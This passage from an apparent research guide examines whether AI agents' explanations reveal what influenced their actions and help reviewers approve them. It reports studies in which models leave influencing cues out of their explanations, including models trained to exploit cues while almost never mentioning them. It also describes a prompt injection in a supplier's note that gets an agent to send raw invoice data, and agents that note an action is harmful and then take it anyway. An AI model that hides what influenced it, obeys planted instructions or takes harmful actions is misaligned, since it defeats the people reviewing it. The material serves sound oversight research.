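| Consequential steps among the top-ranked 0.5% | 55–72% | 8–29% |

Wrong answers may be easier for readers partly because the model often invented the answer in its last step, which is easy to spot. In correct solutions, readers mostly could not find the steps that affected the answer. The models were small and worked on mathematics, so the figures may not apply to agents, but they give little support to the idea that a reviewer can tell from an explanation which part of it mattered.

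When Du and colleagues added a hint to questions about moral judgments, the share of responses with any consequential reasoning step fell from 58% to 15%. The hint stayed in the prompt during resampling, so it could push the model to the same answer whatever reasoning the model wrote. Macar and colleagues removed the hint before resampling, which let them see how much of the hint's influence came through the written reasoning.

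Advantage also misses steps that the model needs but would write on every run. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that the model always evaluates correctly. Working out one part of it may be necessary, but the step has zero advantage because the model does it whenever it resamples. The same problem affects their finding that larger models, and models with long reasoning switched on, more often have a high chance of success from the first step. Du and colleagues infer that these models have effectively solved the problem before they begin, but the models may just reliably solve it by reasoning.

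The same difficulty could arise with the file agent. If the agent calls `settings_old.json` a duplicate in all 100 samples, the developer has no sample with a different reason for comparison. The developer then has to edit the stated reason by hand, and the agent may correct the edit and delete the file anyway.

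## Finding influences that the explanation leaves out

Suppose the file agent reads `notes.txt` and then moves an old draft to a folder called `attic`, explaining, "This draft is out of date, so I am archiving it." The explanation may correctly state why the agent archived the draft, but it leaves out why the agent chose `attic` over an equally suitable folder called `storage`. The agent chose `attic` because a line in `notes.txt` mentions that a colleague likes that name. Editing the explanation won't uncover this influence, because the explanation doesn't mention the note. The developer has to change what the agent reads and see whether the action changes, as in the experiment that varied only the names on résumés.

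### The cue test

The usual method is the cue test. A cue is a piece of text that favours one choice without giving a good reason for it. Researchers run the same task with and without the cue, keep the cases where the cue changed the choice, and count how many explanations mention it. They can do this without access to the model's internals because they added one of the causes to the task themselves.

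Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe one version, in which the worked examples in the prompt always had the correct option in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position for a new question. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their explanations gave detailed arguments for the wrong option and never mentioned the pattern.

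In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic repeated the test on models with a separate reasoning stage. Some cues were fairly innocent, such as "a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is [A]". Others were statements that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the cue had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For the group of cues that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that omitted the cue was substantially longer on average, so the omissions weren't just due to brevity.

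Anthropic then trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting that if the model relied more on its reasoning, that reasoning would also leave out less. Claude mentioned the cues that influenced its answers more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of exam questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a cue pointed to. The models learned to use the cue in over 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

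One weakness of the test is that answers also change by chance. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without any cue. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included a cue to the correct answer, a researcher might have attributed all 16 changes to the cue and faulted the model for not mentioning it. Anthropic's published method corrects for random guessing among all the options, but METR points out that a model that has ruled out two of four options will guess correctly more often than this correction allows for.

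The test also excludes cues that don't change the answer. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many didn't mention the cue in these cases too. Someone overseeing an agent might want to know that it had read a suspicious instruction and ignored it, even though a model needn't mention something that had no effect.

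Where researchers look for the mention matters a great deal. *Lie to Me* (2026) counted mentions separately in the models' reasoning and in their visible answers:

| Model | Mentioned in reasoning | Mentioned in answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

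An explanation field is more like the visible answer than the reasoning, because the model writes it for a reader after it has finished reasoning. A reviewer who sees only the field could therefore miss an influence that the model described openly in its reasoning.

DeepSeek R1's 95.5% is also far above the 39% that Anthropic measured, so we can't compare mention rates between studies that use different cues and counting rules. Even within *Lie to Me*, a language model acting as judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful overall, while a combination of text patterns and another model rated 82.6% faithful.

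### Cues in tool results

In most cue tests, the cue is in the user's message. But agents act mostly on tool results, such as files, web pages and emails, which the user often hasn't read. When an explanation leaves out an influence, the user may still guess it if it came from their own message, but has no way of knowing about it if it came from a file they haven't read.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the location of the cue matters. They wrote 100 scenarios in which a user asks for help with a two-sided question, and gave the model information about which side the user prefers. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. Some versions summarised the preference, while others required the model to infer it from raw material such as old emails.

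In one scenario, a user in Ohio plans to speak at a meeting about a grant to resettle 200 Afghan refugees and asks which arguments to mention. A tool returns the user's earlier messages, which are sympathetic to refugees. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning didn't mention these messages and planned to give balanced talking points. The model then wrote a one-sided case for the grant, including a speech that urged the board to vote yes. When the earlier messages expressed conservative views, the model again planned to be neutral but stressed the cost of the grant and asked for safeguards. A user who read only the reasoning would have expected the same answer both times.

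Gema and colleagues looked for more than a mention. They checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, so a passing reference to the preference wasn't enough. Let $F$ be the share of answers that follow the preference and $V$ the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. The share of all answers that follow the preference without recording the decision is

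$$U = F(1 - V)$$

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those record the decision, $U$ is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$.

In all 15 models, $U$ was higher when the cue came from a tool result than when it came from the user. The difference ranged from 0.03 for Gemma 4-E4B to 0.21 for Qwen 3.5-27B. It was between 0.06 and 0.17 for the five largest models, which have 284 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. $U$ was also usually higher when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, as an agent normally would.

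The cause of the difference is unclear. Models may have learned during training to treat tool results differently, or they may use the information the same way but report it less often. Formatting explains little of it, because the difference remained clear in 14 of the 15 models when the text in the user's message was also formatted like a retrieved record.

Coincidence may explain part of the difference. An answer can match the planted preference even if the preference had no effect on it, in which case there is no decision to record. If cues in tool results affect answers less, more of the matches there will be coincidences, which would raise $U$. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but they did not subtract the remaining coincidences. But coincidences can't have been common for the two OLMo models, because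 their answers rarely matched the cues in tool results.

Asking models to name their sources did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and to state how it shaped the answer, as a developer might in a carefully worded explanation field. The difference between tool results and user messages shrank in seven models and grew in four. In four of the seven, it shrank mostly because $U$ rose for user messages. Only GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models clearly got better at recording the influence of tool results. A developer who adds "name your sources" to a field's description should therefore test whether it works on the model they use.

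Gema and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge how much each answer had been tailored to a preference. Giving it the reasoning as well as the conversation and the answer slightly improved its judgments for cues in user messages but made no clear difference for cues in tool results.

These results are the best recent evidence on the problem, but the models were not fully acting as agents. The researchers wrote the single tool call and its result in advance, and the models only had to answer the user's question. All 15 models have downloadable weights, so the results may not hold for the leading closed models. Finally, the study examined the models' reasoning rather than an explanation field.

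### Simple cues and hard actions

METR argues that these tests use cues that are too simple. A model can use a cue like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so we shouldn't expect the cue to appear in its reasoning. But if using a cue takes several steps, the model has to write some of them down, and a reader can see what it is doing.

To test this, METR created 131 clues of varying difficulty. It combined them with mathematics problems that the model had failed to solve in ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. One clue was a record of a code change, which gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The model had to count the phrase's 54 characters to get 4,056.

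METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning. Only three contained reasoning that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This is strong evidence that complicated reasoning shows up in what the model writes, but METR's standard was more lenient than the one in the cue test. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7, METR counts the reasoning as faithful because it shows the steps. When METR counted reasoning as faithful only if it mentioned the clue, models were unreliable even on complex clues.

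The lenient standard is suited to detecting a complicated plan, but less suited to checking whether an instruction in a file caused a deletion, because the agent could show every step of the deletion and still give the wrong source for the idea.

METR also had a model look for signs of clue use without seeing the clue. It identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It did almost as well when the clue was simple. But the problems in the clue runs were too hard for the models to solve on their own, so an answer without a proper solution was already suspicious. When an agent picks one of two suitable folders, there is no comparable sign of an unstated influence.

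METR says its reassuring results may not apply to simple behaviour, such as taking an applicant's race into account or telling users what they want to hear. Many tool calls are just as simple. The results are therefore most relevant to complicated plans, such as hiding a security flaw in a series of edits across several files, and only if someone reads the reasoning. They don't show that a one-sentence explanation would reveal such a plan.

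In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a different objection. They argue that any short account of a model's computation has to leave things out, so an explanation that omits a cue may be true but incomplete. To test this, they sampled many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a group of $k$ mentioned the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at $k = 16$, but it stayed below 50% for the two small Llama models.

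The 90% is less impressive than it looks. If each explanation has a probability $q$ of mentioning the cue, the chance of at least one mention is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

If each explanation independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the cue ($q = 0.13$), the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it ($k = 16$) is 89%, but a reader who sees only one explanation still has just a 13% chance of learning about the cue. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the chance hardly rose with more explanations for other cues, such as metadata containing the answer. They take this as a sign that the measure separates incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones, but the chance would also hardly rise if $q$ were close to zero for those cues.

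Their other experiment is more convincing. They took reasoning that a model had written with the cue present but that didn't mention it, and attached it to the original question without the cue. With $x$ for the question, $c$ for the reasoning written without the cue, $c_h$ for the reasoning written with it, and $p_h$ for the probability of the answer that the cue favours, the effect that passes through the text is

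$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

When the cue was the professor's opinion, this effect was clearly positive for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Some of the cue's influence had therefore passed through the reasoning, even though a reader would not have learned about the professor from it. This resembles the gradual effect of hints found by resampling, and it means the reasoning wasn't just a justification that the model added afterwards.

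Barez and colleagues take the opposite view, that written reasoning should not count as an explanation unless other evidence supports it. They argue that a model does many computations in parallel, while a series of sentences can describe only one path. For example, researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 found that it combined rough estimates, similar to a lookup table, with more exact addition. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, as children learn at school.

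Barez and colleagues are concerned that people rely on written reasoning anyway. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about such reasoning and estimate that the central claims of 21.7% of them depend on the reasoning being faithful. The first version of their paper, from 2025, gave a share of almost 25%. A manual check of 100 papers suggests that GPT-4o sometimes identified such a claim where a human reader did not.

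The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning can be a necessary part of the computation on hard tasks and that it helps people monitor models. In reply to Zaman and Srivastava, they argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous, even if cue tests overstate how much there is. METR accepts that we can't take everything in a model's reasoning at face value.

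For explanation fields, the evidence favours Barez and colleagues, because most tool calls are simple and the field is too short to hold the working that METR relied on. An explanation that doesn't mention a stray instruction is therefore weak evidence that none influenced the agent.

People leave out causes too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher mental processes. In their best-known study, shoppers compared clothes laid out in a row and chose the item on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by features such as the quality of the fabric, and none mentioned position. Turpin and colleagues' models did much the same when they favoured an option because of its position but justified it by its content. Philosophers still dispute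 what the clothing study shows, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that it doesn't prove introspection untrustworthy. At most, the study shows that a fluent and sincere explanation can omit a real cause. That is a good reason not to treat a model's fluency as evidence that its explanation is complete. The study doesn't show how often models omit causes, or that they do so for the same reason as people. Nor does it justify a lower standard for models. As Barez and colleagues point out, developers can inspect a model's internals, and they can also train it, even by accident, to hide what it is doing.

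### Planting a preference in a tool result

A developer can run the cue test on an agent by planting a preference that is harmless and irrelevant to the task. For example, the agent might have to archive a file in one of two equally suitable folders, `attic` or `storage`, after reading the planted preference in `notes.txt`. The developer has to use the explanation field to ask why the agent chose that folder. Otherwise, the agent may leave out the note only because it wasn't asked about the choice.

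The developer prepares 200 such tasks and runs each one three times:

1. Run the task with a neutral line in `notes.txt` and record which folder the agent chooses.
2. Run it again without changing anything, to see how often the choice changes by itself.
3. Replace the neutral line with a colleague's preference for the folder that the agent did not choose in the first run, and run the task again.

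The developer then repeats the third run with the same sentence in the user's message instead of the file. The following counts are invented:

| | Preference in tool result | Preference in user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Choice changed with the preference ($C$) | 84 | 104 |
| Choice changed without it ($B$) | 24 | 24 |
| Changes due to the preference ($C - B$) | 60 | 80 |
| Changed, and explanation omits the preference ($S$) | 66 | 48 |
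| Omissions after correction ($S - B$) | 42 | 24 |
| Omission rate | 70% | 30% |

Without a correction, the omission rate for tool results would be 66 out of 84, or 79%. But the second run shows that about 24 choices would have changed anyway, and those explanations had no influence to report. Subtracting these cases from both numbers gives

$$\text{omission rate} = \frac{S - B}{C - B} = \frac{66 - 24}{84 - 24} = 70\%$$

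With 200 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 83%. Over all 200, the preference changed the agent's choice but went unmentioned in the explanation in 21% of cases when it came from a tool and in 12% when it came from the user.

The correction assumes that none of the 24 chance changes came with a mention of the preference. The developer can check this by looking at the 116 tasks in which the preference in `notes.txt` didn't change the choice. If the explanations for 25 of these tasks (22%) mention the preference, that is almost the same rate as among the changed choices, where 18 out of 84 (21%) do. In that case, about five of the 24 chance changes probably came with a mention too, so the omission rate is closer to 78%. A reviewer could also learn almost nothing from a mention about whether the preference mattered.

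The developer should decide in advance what counts as a mention. "The notes say that Priya prefers `attic`" clearly counts, but "`attic` is a good name for old files" doesn't, because it presents Priya's preference as the agent's own reason. Two people should independently label a sample of the explanations, because the two methods in *Lie to Me* disagreed so much. If the model's reasoning is available, the developer should score it separately. When the agent mentions the note in its reasoning but not in the field, it has a reporting problem, which rewording the field may fix. Rewording is less likely to help if the note appears in neither.

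Based on METR's argument, the developer can vary the test by having the note describe the colleague's preferred folder indirectly instead of naming it, so that the agent has to combine several facts from different files to identify it. The developer should first check that the agent can't do this without writing out its reasoning. If METR is right, the omission rate in the reasoning should then fall sharply. If it stays high in the explanation field, the field is too short or too far removed from the reasoning to reveal even complicated influences.

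Sometimes the agent will ignore the preference. Without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of METR's clues more than 85% of the time. If the choice changes in 30 tasks with the preference and 24 without it, the preference would account for only about six of the changes, and even that difference could easily be chance. The developer should then report that the preference had little or no measurable effect, and try another cue before calculating an omission rate.

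## Using explanations to approve or refuse actions

Developers also hope explanations will help reviewers decide which of an agent's actions to approve. That depends on what reviewers see, how closely they look, and whether an explanation makes them better at telling good actions from bad ones.

### How an approval works

Preloop's *Per-Tool Justification* describes a typical arrangement, in which an administrator marks a tool as needing a justification and an approval. Preloop then adds a required `justification` argument to the tool's definition and rejects any call that leaves it empty. In the example, an agent that maintains a web service tries to restart it with `kubectl rollout restart deployment/api`. Its justification is that the service has been returning errors since a configuration change, and that a restart will load the corrected configuration.

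Preloop removes the justification from the arguments, holds the call and notifies a reviewer by email, Slack or phone. The notification shows the justification under the label "Agent reasoning", then the command, then buttons to approve or decline. The log records the tool's name, its arguments, the justification, the decision and the time.

The label is misleading because the text is an explanation, not the model's reasoning. Preloop also lists `justification` after `command`, so the model will usually write the command first and then justify it. The reviewer reads the justification first, and so already has a favourable account of the command in mind when reading it.

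Preloop's notification has no button for changing the command. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve people used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and asks for approval before irreversible steps. Four wanted to propose an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting. But an edited command is a new action and needs its own check.

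### What a reviewer can learn from the explanation

The justification for the restart depends on someone having already corrected the configuration, which the command alone doesn't show. If nobody has, the restart will load the faulty version again. The reviewer can check whether the configuration was corrected, and can check afterwards whether the errors stopped. An explanation can also reveal that the agent misunderstood the goal, for example if the user wanted the service taken offline for maintenance.

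The justification can't show that nothing else influenced the agent. The line "restart the API to fix this" in an error log might have prompted the command, and the justification could still read the same. Explanations often leave out such influences, as the cue tests showed. This omission matters most if the reviewer clicks "don't ask again", which relies on the agent having the same good reason next time.

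### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with an earlier figure of 93%. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were fine. To measure attention, someone has to slip in a request that the reviewer should refuse.

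Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers by replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue". The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. Real users may refuse more often when their own files are at risk, but they could do much better than 13.6% and still approve most dangerous commands.

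Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully than individual commands, or find more in them to disagree with. Either way, they probably scrutinize an explanation of the whole plan more than an explanation of its fiftieth command.

Users' descriptions of their own habits are consistent with this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. In response to another question, 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Adding a paragraph of explanation to every prompt could therefore make reviewers less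 careful.

People also approve unwanted actions that nobody has argued for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The prompts described each action without recommending it. People who reviewed every action individually let through about 40% of the unwanted ones. Reducing the number of prompts did not by itself make people more careful. Another group set rules in advance and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but about 60% of the unwanted actions went ahead, mostly because someone approved them.

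### When an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing

In most experiments on explanations, people judge answers to questions, which is simpler than judging actions. The worry that explanations increase over-reliance on AI predates AI agents. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with an AI's recommendations whether or not the recommendations were right. Later work suggested an exception for explanations that make an answer easier to verify.

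In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate headlines and trivia statements before and after reading explanations by GPT-3. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones, although people found them less credible when the conclusion didn't follow logically. The trivia results need some caution, because one published example counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, when flight recorders are in fact orange.

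Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. These are the shares of people who gave the same answer as Theta:

| Shown with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
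|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The rise for wrong answers was only 4.6 points, with a 95% interval of about −2 to +11 if we treat the responses as independent. But a reviewer needs explanations that lower agreement with wrong answers, and there is no sign that these did. People who saw an explanation with a wrong answer were also more confident, and the share who would have asked a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%.

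Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on people who could follow the subject but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. About 25 people in each group judged eight answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
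|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table only partly supports this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but of right answers by nearly 14. The full reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided arguments did. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

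In the same study, DeepSeek R1 produced the answers, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, then wrote arguments for them. In 83% of cases, participants said that V3's arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning. They preferred an account by a model that had not produced the answer, so a reviewer's feeling of understanding the agent is poor evidence that the explanation is faithful.

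Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found something similar when people checked an agent's completed work. In one of their studies, people who accepted a wrong result often said that the process looked reasonable. People recognized the fewest wrong results (39%) when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the most (65%) when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between displays.

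The team then built an interface around requirements and assumptions, with links to the supporting evidence, and tested it on twelve new people. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong results with each of the new and old interfaces. Their confidence in those mistaken approvals rose from 3.6 with the old interface to 4.8 with the new one, on a seven-point scale. When they found an error, they did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface. It put a green tick next to any requirement that the agent's record listed as met, even if it had not been met, which may have contributed to the misplaced confidence.

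### When explanations helped

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), explanations appear to help people evaluate plans. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. For plans from GPT-4o, they judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 correctly without explanations and 1.76 with them, while their trust in the planner did not clearly change. But the researchers wrote the explanations, and each one stated whether the plan was correct, for example that it was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4. People read this before giving their verdict, whereas those without explanations decided before learning the outcome. The experiment therefore measures how much a correct assessment of the plan helps people, and an agent can't provide that assessment if it fails to detect the fault in its own plan.

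In the same study, people could pick a step from which GPT-4o would rewrite the plan. Their trust rose slightly and their accuracy fell slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. Even so, a plan can still be wrong after a person has helped revise it.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that model-written explanations raised 20 volunteers' accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25% on twelve questions about how far one party should trust another. These averages don't distinguish volunteers who checked the steps from those who followed a model that was usually right, and the two groups would behave very differently when the model was wrong.

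Kim and colleagues found that explanations were more useful for spotting wrong answers when they contradicted themselves. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. One explanation put more than two thirds of South America's people in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Readers could find this mistake with simple arithmetic, without knowing the answer.

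Sources also lowered agreement with wrong answers, though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When people clicked, they correctly answered 37.0% of the questions that Theta got wrong, compared with 24.2% when they did not. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway.

An explanation saves a reviewer work when checking it is cheaper than checking the action. Suppose that checking the action directly takes time $t_a$, checking the explanation takes $t_e$, and the explanation's evidence settles the matter in a share $s$ of cases. In the remaining cases, the reviewer has to check the action as well. Starting with the explanation is faster on average if

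$$t_e + (1-s)\,t_a < t_a, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad t_e < s\,t_a$$

For example, if an agent asks to delete `settings_old.json` and names the file it duplicates, a reviewer can compare the two in ten seconds. If a full check takes two minutes and the comparison makes it unnecessary in 60% of cases, the average review time falls from 120 seconds to 58. An explanation such as "this file is no longer needed" saves no time, because to check it the reviewer must search every program that might use the file.

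In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on approvals. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. A malicious instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but the action is wrong because of where the file's contents came from.

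Eighty volunteers made twelve decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests, using one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

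The last display used two sentences to state the consequence, which was that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. It linked this statement to the events behind it, and the reviewer had to judge whether the user had allowed the attachment to be sent. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The effect of stating the consequence is uncertain, with an adjusted drop of 7.9 points and a 95% interval from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8.

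All of these facts came from a separate monitor, not from the agent's own account. The monitor recorded what the agent did and which files it built from which others. The experiment therefore supports giving reviewers an explanation of the action's consequences, and suggests that software outside the agent should supply the facts.

Better displays also lead reviewers to refuse more safe requests and spend longer reading. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and that the rates above still apply. With the short description, reviewers would approve 11 of the 20 unsafe requests and refuse about 82 safe ones. With the consequence stated, they would approve about five unsafe requests and refuse about 139 safe ones, and the extra reading would take nearly five hours. This tradeoff is worthwhile for payments or deletions but not for listing a folder. The real figures would probably be worse,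 since reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request are likely to be less attentive than volunteers for whom half the requests were unsafe.

### Reading an explanation as an argument

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that people making decisions should treat a model's explanation as an argument to evaluate, without trusting it as a report of how the model reached its output. An explanation is then useful if it brings out assumptions, uncertainties and alternatives. In medicine, for instance, a model could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor.

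This fits how people handle arguments elsewhere. A judge, for example, can assess a lawyer's argument on its merits even though the lawyer argues for whichever side pays. But the judge also hears the other side and sees the evidence, whereas an approval prompt normally contains only one short argument for the action. The two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment are closer to what a judge hears, and the low acceptance of wrong answers in that condition is mildly encouraging.

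Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". This warning applies when the reviewer relies on the agent's motive, as when granting standing permission, and treating the explanation as an argument doesn't solve the problem there. But the warning is too strong for a single action whose facts the reviewer can check, such as deleting a duplicate file.

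A model can give a good argument and still take the wrong action. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's o4-mini set permissions on a computer. It reasoned that `chmod 777`, which lets everyone on the machine read, change and run a file, was insecure, and recommended `chmod 700`, which gives those rights only to the file's owner. It then ran `chmod 777`. A reviewer given that reasoning as the justification should accept it, because its claims are correct and its conclusion follows. The reviewer could find the mismatch only by checking the digits in the command.

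Sometimes reading the command isn't enough either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so a reviewer has to open the script. The study found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to their files. For `report.csv`, the reviewer would also have to check the steps that produced the file. A reviewer can use an argument to decide where to look, but still has to make these inspections.

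A reviewer who reads an explanation critically can also find an objection that the agent wrote down. In *SEAM* (2026), agents that filled in online forms often wrote down why an action was harmful, such as booking an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker, and then confirmed it. They did so in 50% to 87% of the harmful runs, depending on the model and its settings. A reviewer who saw that text could have stopped the booking. An agent that only has to explain in one sentence how an action serves the goal might leave the objection out, so a developer could also require it to give the strongest reason against the action.

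A persuasive explanation can mislead automated reviewers too. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found this with a reviewer that based its decisions on the agent's own text.

### Keeping explanations as records

An explanation can still be useful after the action. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest keeping explanations for auditing and debugging, and so that people affected by an automated decision can contest it. They add that explanations alone are not enough when an agent acts autonomously and the stakes are high. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of practitioners wanted a lasting record or audit log. One interviewee wanted the log to include every command the agent ran.

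Guidance on agents has included similar recommendations for several years. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* named the "legibility of agent activity" as a critical practice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite it but warn that describing and summarising an agent's steps can create an "illusion of accountability". Participants in their study had a detailed record of the agent's actions but still missed important errors.

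An auditor needs to distinguish what the agent claimed from what other software observed. For a deletion, the agent might claim that the file is a duplicate, while other software records the exact command, the contents of both files at the time, and the result. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records an agent's calls and their effects without relying on the agent's description. Preloop's log keeps the explanation separate from the tool call's arguments, but its documented fields don't include the tool's result or the name of the person who approved the call.

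The record should also show what the reviewer saw and checked. Otherwise an auditor may take "approved" to mean that somebody examined the action. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so a developer shouldn't use a history of approvals as evidence that the user wants the agent to do the same thing unasked. The log should show that the agent ran exactly what the reviewer approved. If an argument changes after approval, the request has to go back to the reviewer.

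### A routine that starts with the action

For an action that is hard to undo, the approval screen can keep the explanation hidden until the reviewer has looked at the action and made a provisional decision. With the file agent, a review might go like this:

1. Read the user's original request and any restrictions, in the user's own words.
2. Read the exact call. Here it deletes `settings_old.json`. If the call runs a script or sends a file, open the script or find out where the file came from.
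3. Find out what will change and whether a backup exists. Software can show this next to the call.
4. Decide provisionally whether the request covers this action, and record "yes", "no" or "unsure".
5. Open the explanation. Pick out the claims that would change the decision if they were false, such as "it is a duplicate" and "no program uses it", and check them against the files.
6. Look for an objection or an assumption that the first look missed. If the explanation describes a different action from the call, refuse the call.
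7. Approve, edit or refuse. An edited call goes back to step 2. If an "unsure" would become a "yes" only because the explanation sounds sensible, refuse or ask for evidence.
8. Save the call, the explanation, both decisions, the checks and the result.

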